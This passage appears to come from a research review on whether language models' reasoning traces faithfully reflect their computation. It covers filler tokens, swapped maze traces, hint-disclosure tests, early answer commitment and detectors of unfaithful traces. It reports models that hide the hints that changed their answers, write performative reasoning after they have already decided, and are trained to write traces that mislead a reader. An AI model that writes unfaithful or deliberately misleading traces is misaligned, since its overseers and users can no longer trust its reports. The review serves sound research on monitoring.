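As stated, the inequality means only that the added text is useful. It can hold for a row of dots or for a correct derivation, even one the model follows at every step. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with all the other explanations and with ordinary reasoning.

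More specifically, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the tokens bring a problem closer to those the model trained on, though they call this idea speculative. If they are right, an augmentation that works for one model may fail for another. The best fillers did differ between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, but that difference would be expected under many other explanations too. A proper test would need a measure of how close a problem is to the training data, with and without the trace, and the maze studies had only informal judgements of this.

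### A cue that changes how the model answers

Filler might also act as a cue that makes a model keep to the short answer format, or that changes how much attention the answer gives to the examples and the question. If so, filler could still help when its tokens can't attend to the question, as it did in Qwen3-235B. The wrong cue could also badly hurt performance, as when a list of animals made Qwen3.5-397B stop following the answer format.

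One experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* shows how little a cue may need to contain. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B two school mathematics questions in one prompt and had it write a trace for each. Reinforcement learning rewarded a correct answer to the second question and penalised any mention of that question in the first trace. The model learned to write an empty-sounding first trace and answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored it completely. The model needed something in that place, but it didn't matter what. (It still had its trace for the second question, which did the real work.)

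The same paper cites Shi and colleagues (2025), who attribute gains from meaningless tokens to a shift in activity in the feed-forward layers. They reproduced the gains by intervening on the model as it ran. If a general shift is enough, the tokens don't have to hold any results.

But a cue can't explain everything. Brauer and colleagues' transplants moved DeepSeek's answer towards the answer to one particular other problem, which a general cue wouldn't do. It's also unclear why a cue would have to come after the question, as filler had to for Claude Opus 4.5.

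### Information in the choice of tokens

A reasoning trace about canned peas could still carry information about a shark's bones if the model chose the irrelevant words based on the problem. This is possible when the model writes the tokens, but not when the experimenter supplies fixed filler. Ramji and colleagues' abstract tokens seem to be an example, since shuffling them lowered accuracy.

Traces are less likely to carry information about the problem in models trained on randomly swapped traces, because their training did not encourage different traces for different problems. Accuracy was no higher in the iGSM variant where the length of the trace did reveal the number of operations.

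Reinforcement learning could create such a code, because it rewards any trace that leads to a correct plan. The swapped Wilson model improved a great deal under this training, and the published results don't rule out a code. In the two-question experiment, however, the first trace never held information about the second question under any reward the researchers tried, because the model always found an easier way to score well. Training a classifier to guess the maze from the trace would be a simple way to check the maze models for a code.

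### Two missing controls

The maze study needs two more comparisons to separate these explanations. One is with a model trained on the same mazes and plans, but with each trace replaced by a repeated blank token. The number of blanks should match the length of the swapped trace, because the length of the correct trace would reveal how hard the maze is. No one seems to have published this comparison for mazes.

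The other control would use a model already trained on swapped traces. The experimenter would let it write its irrelevant trace, replace that trace with one it wrote for another maze, and then let it write the plan. The random-token test above is similar, but it used a model that also wrote a relevant trace.

The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the gain | Model trained on blanks | Swapped model given another irrelevant trace |
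|---|---|---|
| Extra positions | About as good as with swapped traces, if it learns to use the blanks | No change |
| Consistent format | About as good as with swapped traces | No change |
| Practice on maze text | About as good as with plans alone | No change |
| Cue | About as good as with swapped traces | No change if the new trace contains the same cue |
| Choice of tokens | About as good as with plans alone | Fewer mazes solved |

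(Prompt augmentation isn't in the table because it is compatible with every outcome.)

If the blanks didn't help, the result would be hard to interpret, because the maze model might have failed to learn to use blanks that could have helped it. Pfau and colleagues' models could use dots after the right training but learned nothing useful when trained on dots alone. A stricter version of the replacement test would help here. The experimenter would also copy over the hidden states from the other maze, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. If the model then failed, that would suggest it had been working on its own maze while writing about another.

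### From unrelated traces to ordinary ones

Whichever explanation is right, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. An unrelated trace can help a model to answer correctly.
2. So the fact that a trace helps does not establish that it is faithful.
3. So ordinary traces are not faithful.

The move from 1 to 2 is sound, because a single unrelated trace that helps is a counterexample to the rule that every useful trace is faithful. Writing ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", these two lines are equivalent:

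∃t: t is useful and t is not faithful

not ∀t: if t is useful, then t is faithful

The conclusion in 3 is about all ordinary traces, or at least most, so a counterexample of a different kind can't support it. Similarly, patients who recover after taking a sugar pill show that recovery doesn't prove a drug works, but they don't show that drugs never work.

The experiments do make usefulness weaker evidence than it once seemed. By Bayes' rule, learning that a trace is useful changes the odds that it is faithful like this:

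new odds = old odds × P(useful | faithful) / P(useful | not faithful)

Suppose someone believes that 90% of faithful traces help and only 10% of unfaithful ones do. Finding that a trace helps would then multiply their odds that it is faithful by 9. If they raise the second figure to 60% after seeing the maze and filler results, the same finding would multiply those odds by only 1.5. (All these percentages are invented.) That is weak evidence, but it still supports faithfulness. It would count against faithfulness only if unfaithful traces helped more often than faithful ones.

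Results from the swapped models also may not generalise, because their training taught them not to rely on the content of their traces. A swapped trace has the wrong walls and the wrong goal, so a model that copied its plan from the trace would nearly always fail. A model trained on correct traces can easily get the plan right by copying the route from the trace. The two models may therefore solve mazes in quite different ways, even though they have the same architecture.

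This could explain why swapped traces did so much better than correct ones on random-wall mazes. The model trained on correct traces often made search mistakes on these mazes, and when it did, its plan was usually wrong. It may have done worse because it relied on its trace, so those mistakes carried over into the plan. The model trained on swapped traces would not have had this problem. Nobody has tested this explanation either, but it's a reason we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model uses its trace.

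Invalid traces from models trained only on correct ones seem closer to what 3 requires. Stechly and colleagues also found that the original models of Lehnert and colleagues, which had 15 million to 175 million parameters, produced correct plans after invalid traces. But an invalid trace may still carry useful computation, as the jumbled iGSM traces seem to have done. Puduppully and colleagues accept this. They write that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure whether traces are faithful.

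### The case that readable meaning is accidental

In a separate argument, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning that people can read, but say this meaning may be a "fortuitous coincidence". Human writing is full of worked solutions, so a model trained on it will write text that looks like one, whatever it computes. They compare this to imitating a cultural routine. If a model would write "let me check that" whether or not it is checking, the phrase is no evidence that it is.

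Training on final answers also doesn't require the words in the trace to reflect the computation, so Kambhampati and colleagues expect that even accidental readability may fade as models get more reinforcement learning. Their strongest argument is that we should expect fluent reasoning and correct answers whether or not the trace is faithful, so anyone who wants to rely on the trace needs other evidence.

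Another experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* rewarded a model for writing traces that led it to the right answer but misled an untrained copy of it. The model learned to give the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The copy followed the argument to the wrong answer, while the trained model had learned to return to the answer before the cue word. The trained model's answer depended on the trace, but anyone who read the trace in the ordinary way would have misunderstood it. Because the reward favoured misleading traces, the result shows that training can produce them, but not that it usually does.

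The thesis covers only the raw tokens a model writes before its answer. It doesn't cover summaries written afterwards or instructions to outside software, which that software must be able to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues don't object to studying how the tokens help the model itself.

Some of Kambhampati and colleagues' supporting arguments are weaker. DeepSeek's R1 paper highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model seemed to notice a mistake. They reply that the model has no internal state that could undergo such a change, and that its next step differs only by one extra token. But the model's hidden states made "aha" a likely token, and later positions can read those states. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether those states record that the model found a mistake.

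They also say that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer. The argument from serial depth provides part of such a theory, but it doesn't show that the words mean what a reader would take them to mean.

### Replies

The iGSM results are the best experimental reply. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces solved about five times as many as the one trained on swapped traces. This gap would be hard to explain if the content of the traces didn't matter. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalising to harder problems, and describe their findings as narrower than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter. They also cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that worked examples with wrong steps in a prompt kept most of their benefit, but only if the steps were relevant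 and in a sensible order.

This reply shows that content can be useful, but not that it is faithful. A defender of the thesis could say that the model uses the numbers in the trace but produces the surrounding words only because it learned to write that way. This claim is weaker than the paper's suggestion that the link between readable meaning and internal computation may be spurious.

The models in the maze study also differ greatly from the ones people use. In a small maze model, the word "close" gets its only meaning from the maze data, and in the swapped data it has nothing to do with the maze in the question. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text in which later sentences depend on what earlier ones mean. Kambhampati and colleagues treat the human reasoning in that text as an alternative explanation for readable traces. But learning to predict that reasoning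 could also teach a model to compute with the steps it writes. Qwen3-8B did better on long corridors when its traces were about the right maze, which is consistent with this possibility.

Scale can also reduce faithfulness, because larger models can do more without writing it down. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is what we would expect if it had learned the explanation from people and the method on its own. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier systems, and their warning applies to reassuring results as well as worrying ones.

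Researchers also disagree about what the length of a trace shows. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that common forms of reinforcement learning spread the final reward equally over all the tokens, which favours longer traces even if the model isn't reasoning any better. In 2026, Hu raised the related concern that traces might be "performative scaffolding", text that supports later text without representing the computation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) replies that scaffolding should track a problem only loosely, or through crude features such as the length of the question. But the paper finds that the extra effort models spend on sums with carrying closely matches the extra effort people spend. This effect weakens with the format of the problem similarly in both, and the match improves in larger models.

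The finding that traces are longer for harder sums is evidence against the idea that trace length is arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, which the paper leaves open, because a longer trace can still misdescribe how the model did the sum. In the small maze model, trace length also tracked difficulty almost perfectly on familiar mazes but did not track it on unfamiliar ones.

The thesis has also found some sympathy outside the research papers. Quanta Magazine quotes Weiyan Shi, who worked on a separate study of reasoning traces, as saying only that traces "may not be linked to the final output". In *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, chrhenning goes further than Kambhampati and colleagues and suggests that it may be fundamentally impossible to look inside the cognitive processes of language models. That seems too pessimistic, since Brauer and colleagues could often recover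 a hidden number from a row of dots and showed that the answer depended on the states that held the number. Similar methods could test whether the words of an ordinary trace match the computation behind them.

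## Is reasoning that is about the task any more faithful?

Reasoning about the task usually affects the answer more than filler does, especially on hard problems. On easy questions, large models often settle on an answer early and keep writing as if they were still working it out. They also leave out some of what influenced their answers. Each test below checks for one way a trace could fail to describe the computation. None measures faithfulness directly, because nobody has an independent record of how a large model reached its answer.

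### Changing the text of a trace

If an answer depends on a trace, changing the trace should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues, who found no benefit from dots in 2023, also cut real chains of thought short, put mistakes in them and reworded them. They used the same assistant model and eight multiple-choice tests as in their experiment with dots. The model's chains of thought were about four sentences long.

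In the truncation test, researchers cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. On three school science tests, the answer with the whole chain differed from the answer with no chain less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems.

In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of all Huhulians who own at least four is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The other model changed the 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written step. An unchanged answer would have been harder to interpret, because the assistant might have ignored the reasoning or noticed the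 mistake and corrected it.

A trace can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point, but it influenced the answers more than it did on any other test except algebra. It must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

In the third test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of each chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed, so the assistant's original wording probably didn't contain useful hidden information.

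Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, ran a more drastic version with Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. They gave a model a finished trace, damaged in various ways, and asked only for the answer. These are the results for one of their eight combinations of a model that wrote the traces and a model that read them:

| What the model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
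| Question only | 49.9% |
| Question and trace, all words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Question and trace, three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3% |
| Question and trace, sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Question and intact trace | 84.2% |

Wikipedia passages on the same topic, about as long as the traces, barely helped, so the traces weren't just acting as filler or background reading. Removing the sentences that stated an answer made little difference, so the models weren't simply copying a conclusion.

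Wang and Wei conclude that a fixed trace helps mainly through its words and short phrases, and that the order of the argument contributes little. This seems right for a model that reads a finished trace, because every intermediate result is already there. But the model that wrote the trace may have needed the second result to get the third. In the earlier study of corrupted mathematics, training on steps in random order gave no improvement, which suggests that order matters more for writing a trace than for reading one.

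### Planting a hint

Changing the text of a trace can't reveal an influence that doesn't appear in it. To look for such influences, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace shows that the model used it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed these biases without mentioning them in their traces.

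Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the acknowledgment rate slightly before it levelled off. When a model was instead trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

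Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model chose the hinted option with the hint and a different option without it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

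| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosed in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found that a model's size barely predicted its rate.

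DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted more as an admission. The scoring method can change the results just as much. When Young searched the same traces for keywords and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of judges, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Nearly all these traces mentioned the professor, but in many of them the model didn't say it was following the professor's advice. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for measuring how often models are honest about their reasons.

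A model that doesn't mention the hint may also still be reasoning faithfully. The method treats every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, but the model might have switched anyway. Models may also report some kinds of hint much more readily than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

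A companion study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared the traces with the final answers users see. In the 10,506 cases where the answer followed a hint, keywords for the hint appeared in both places 32.4% of the time, only in the trace 55.4%, and in neither 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers. Some of the matches may be accidental because the keywords included ordinary words like "source" and "evaluation", but the traces still revealed much more than the answers did.

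A trace is incomplete, and so not fully faithful, if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. But checking for the hint is a narrow test, because a trace that mentions it could still describe the rest of the reasoning falsely.

### When is the answer fixed?

A model might settle on option B before it writes any reasoning and then discuss all four options at length. It could do this even without a hint, so researchers have looked for the point at which the answer stops changing.

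In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. The first used a probe trained on the model's hidden states. The second interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and either named the answer the model had settled on or said that it couldn't tell. If the probe can predict the answer well before Gemini can, the text doesn't show how far the model has got. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

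They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. In one example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

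Other traces recorded a real change in the model's answer. In one, the task was to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3, and DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the Python 2 answer. At step 38, its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new one.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether phrases like "wait" reflect real changes in the model's belief. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, which overstates a roughly twofold difference. They also found no consistent pattern in whether the phrase came before or after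 the internal shift.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also report early commitment. Several families of reasoning models moved abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure, step by step, when a model commits to an answer and when that answer appears in its text. They tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks and counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58% were what they call confabulated steps, where the model keeps writing but the logit lens reading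 barely changes.

The 61.9% figure deserves some caution. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 19.3% for the 14-billion one and 89.7% for the 32-billion one. Faithfulness seems unlikely to vary this much within one model family, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how each model words its answers. Also, one of the checks, that the committed answer never changes during a confabulated step, is nearly true by definition.

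Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points (p = 0.78), while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. So the answers don't seem to have depended much on the confabulated steps.

An early answer doesn't by itself make the rest of a trace pointless or false. If we check a sum and find no mistake, our answer stays the same, but the check could have changed it. Also, a model that is interrupted and forced to answer may work out an answer on the spot, so a forced answer shows what the model could answer at that point, which may differ from what it had already decided.

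### Easy questions and hard ones

The case for ordinary traces is much stronger on problems that the model can't solve without them. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's probe and forced answers started near chance and improved gradually, and the text reader improved with them. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose over the course of a trace:

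| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A figure near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it became readable inside the model. DeepSeek-R1's figure is very close to zero on the hard questions. GPT-OSS-120B's gap also shrinks, but only to about half its size on MMLU, so the description of reasoning on hard questions as "genuine" fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-OSS-120B.

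Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In tasks that required choosing a software tool, the answer never changed in 87% to 99% of traces, depending on the model. It never changed in 50% to 68% of traces for multiple-choice questions, and in 8% to 31% for mathematics problems with numerical answers. A model is less likely to guess the right number early than the right one of four options, so guessing may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

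Datta and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. That average includes the tool tasks, where the model hardly ever changed its answer. On mathematics, it changed its answer in about 80% of traces, or 76.5% after they filtered out brief flips. For most of the mathematics problems, the model settled on an answer late enough for the reasoning to matter.

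Even on three difficult benchmarks, including problems from the 2026 AIME competition, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the answer had stopped changing. A trace can therefore contain both the work that produced an answer and a long passage written afterward.

What counts as hard depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of their eight tests. When they gave models sums of two to sixteen numbers, larger models relied less on the written steps, and every model relied on them more when the sums were harder. Similarly, when Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek models on MMLU, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and reached its answers mostly in the second half of its traces.

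The argument from opaque serial depth predicts roughly this, but it is about whether the model depends on its reasoning tokens and doesn't show that the words describe the computation accurately.

Li and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, chains of thought tended to help more where the timing of the text matched the internal readings less closely (r = −0.42). This pattern depends heavily on ProsQA, a benchmark that involves finding routes through a network of facts, and a rank correlation was not significant. On GPQA Diamond, agreement was between 69.5% and 81.2% in all nine models, which fits better with the DeepSeek-R1 result. ProsQA still gives reason for caution, because a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, but the timing matched on only 32.9% of steps.

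### Which steps matter?

Even when an answer depends on a trace, the trace may contain hundreds of sentences, and only some of them affect the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that do in 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so its answer could easily be right or wrong.

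For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it. They also had it continue 100 times from just before it, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. By this measure, sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt mattered more than those containing calculations or recalled facts.

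When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer after each sentence, the calculations ranked highest. Both results can be true, as one of their problems shows. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five digits takes up to four binary digits, and the model first pursued 20 as the answer. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. A sentence proposing to check the first digit could change the model's answer. After that sentence, the model would probably do the same arithmetic in nearly every continuation, so resampling the arithmetic changes little. But a model forced to answer before the arithmetic may not have the result yet.

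They also blocked later text from attending to one sentence at a time. The effects on later sentences correlated weakly with the resampling results (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences close together). This is good evidence that, on problems at the edge of a model's ability, some sentences influence the rest of the reasoning.

Can a reader tell which ones? Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this with language models as the readers. They defined a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

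advantage = P(final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(final answer | trace before the step)

Here "final answer" means whatever answer the original trace ended with. They estimated the probability at each point from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the probability by more than 0.1.

One trace about a geometry problem contains two very similar sentences. The first, which suggests there may be an error in the problem setup, made no difference. The second, which suggests the error may be in the coordinates of point A, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

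Consequential steps are rare, making up about 2% of steps in the traces of Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. But they appeared in almost all traces for hard AIME problems and in far fewer for easy school arithmetic, which is consistent with the timing studies.

Readers were bad at finding the important steps. Du and colleagues ranked the steps by how important a reader thought they were and scored the ranking against the measurements. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect reader could score only about 0.6 on their scale, while random guessing would score about 0.02. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of what was possible. Training on measured steps raised scores to 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but trained readers scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right answer. When they picked the 0.5% of steps that looked most important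 in those right-answer traces, they were right 8% to 16% of the time. The study didn't test people, and most of the traces came from small models.

A step with no advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that has to evaluate a long logical expression and always writes out each part correctly. Removing a part might ruin the answer, but resampling it changes nothing because the model writes the same thing every time. So we can't tell from a low score whether a step is idle text or a reliable part of the calculation.

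The same point weakens one of their conclusions. With Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode turned on, 61% of traces were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24%. Du and colleagues infer that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so the model may still have had to solve the problem by writing out that reasoning, and just been very likely to succeed.

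They also combined their measure with a hint test, using 100 stories about everyday moral conflicts in which most people thought the story's author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered that the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested that answer. The suggestion also reduced the share of traces with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most cases it seems to have determined the answer before the model started to reason, which could happen whether or not the trace mentioned the suggestion.

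### Detecting unfaithful traces from internal states

A model's hidden states might reveal which traces are unfaithful when the text doesn't. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It is based on the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues' refinement of the logit lens.

The method starts with pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. It computes the average difference between their hidden states at each layer and each stage of the trace, then finds the vocabulary words closest to that difference. For a new trace, it measures how strongly the hidden states match these words, where they match, and how the match changes across layers and stages. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

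Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 50%. Over five datasets, the VERITAS method averaged 74.9% with Qwen3 and 73.7% with Llama 3.1. On the Qwen3 traces, a language model that read only the text averaged 57.5%. The best alternative method for Qwen3, which also used Qwen3's internal predictions, averaged 65.5%.

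The results vary a lot between datasets. On BonaFide, VERITAS scored 85.2% with Qwen3, but an ordinary probe on the last token of the trace scored 81.9%. On a set of hard biology questions, a slightly simpler version of VERITAS scored only 60.3%.

The words that Wang and colleagues found suggest that faithful traces stay closer to the details of the question, while unfaithful ones start explaining and reporting early. This is plausible, but the words could partly reflect a difference in style between the two groups. The detector learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so it can't be more reliable than those labels. It also makes too many mistakes to show whether a particular trace is faithful.

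### The tests side by side

| Test | Property it measures | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Causal dependence on the rest of the trace | Having the whole chain changed under 10% of school science answers and over 60% of algebra answers (Lanham and colleagues) |
| Insert a mistake | Causal dependence on a written step | Strongest on algebra and logic, weakest on easy science (Lanham and colleagues) |
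| Reword or shuffle a finished trace | Which features of the text help a model that reads it | Relevant words matter a lot, sentence order very little (Wang and Wei) |
| Plant a hint | Whether the trace names a known influence, one part of faithfulness | Disclosure from 25% to 90%, depending on the model, the hints and the scoring (Young) |
| Track the answer during the trace | Whether the text shows when the answer became fixed | Early on easy questions, more gradual on hard ones (Boppana and colleagues) |
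| Resample from each step | How much a step changes the likely answer | A few steps matter, often plans and doubts (Bogdan and colleagues) |
| Ask a reader which steps matter | Whether importance is visible in the text | Poor, especially when the answer is right (Du and colleagues) |
| Classify the hidden states | Agreement with existing labels of faithfulness | About 75% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50% (Wang and colleagues) |

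## What may a user or auditor conclude from a reasoning trace?

In a small study, reading traces made people more willing to accept correct answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. Auditors often care more about what a model did and why than about its answer. Reading a trace can help them notice problems they would otherwise miss, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

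### Do traces help people judge answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology were correct. The participants had studied science but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

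Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments. The figures are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| R1's full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
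| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% with no explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 43.6% with the summary. These figures contradict their statement that traces significantly increased false trust. They attribute the high rate without an explanation to the participants' limited knowledge. People who saw traces accepted more answers overall (64.5%, compared with 57.3%), but the extra answers they accepted were correct.

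People who saw the trace made just as many right judgments as people who saw arguments for and against the answer, although the abstract also says that only the arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers.

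People who saw traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also rated whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. By the paper's figures, when they found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted about 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. So a reader's sense that a trace made things clear says little about whether the answer is right. (People may also have rated a trace as helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

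Whether a trace helped also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Those who said they couldn't solve a problem judged correctly 58.9% of the time with a trace and 46.7% without one. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 63.6% of the time with a trace and 80.0% without one. These subgroups are small.

### Clear explanations of someone else's reasoning

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reported the ratings mentioned earlier, in which people found R1's traces hard to follow even though those traces were the best for training models. The raters lived in the United States, and most had university degrees. Each rater read one kind of trace for the same five questions and rated it from 1 to 5.

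| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries of R1 traces | Explanations written afterwards | Traces written by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated the program's traces clearest, but those traces were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance and should produce explanations for users separately.

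That would make explanations easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate about the model. The traces people rated clearest came from a program that picked out the relevant facts from the passage, so they didn't describe any model's reasoning. In 83.0% of cases, Palod and colleagues' participants said that DeepSeek V3's one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own traces, even though V3 hadn't produced the answers it argued for. A separate explanation can also mislead, since the group that saw these arguments accepted more wrong answers than any other.

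Palod and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted the answers as much as people who saw only genuine ones.

### Check the answer or read the trace?

The argument of Kambhampati and colleagues suggests checking the answer itself when a user only wants it to be correct. They describe systems that pair a model with an outside verifier, which tests each proposed solution and may report what is wrong with it. In the maze experiments, a verifier needs only the maze and the plan, not the trace.

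This works only where someone can check the answer. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't check it. For many medical or legal questions, no mechanical verifier exists, and Kambhampati and colleagues warn that using another language model as the verifier has known problems. Checking the answer also doesn't show how the model got it. A hiring model might choose a well-qualified candidate for an illegal reason, and its choice alone wouldn't reveal that.

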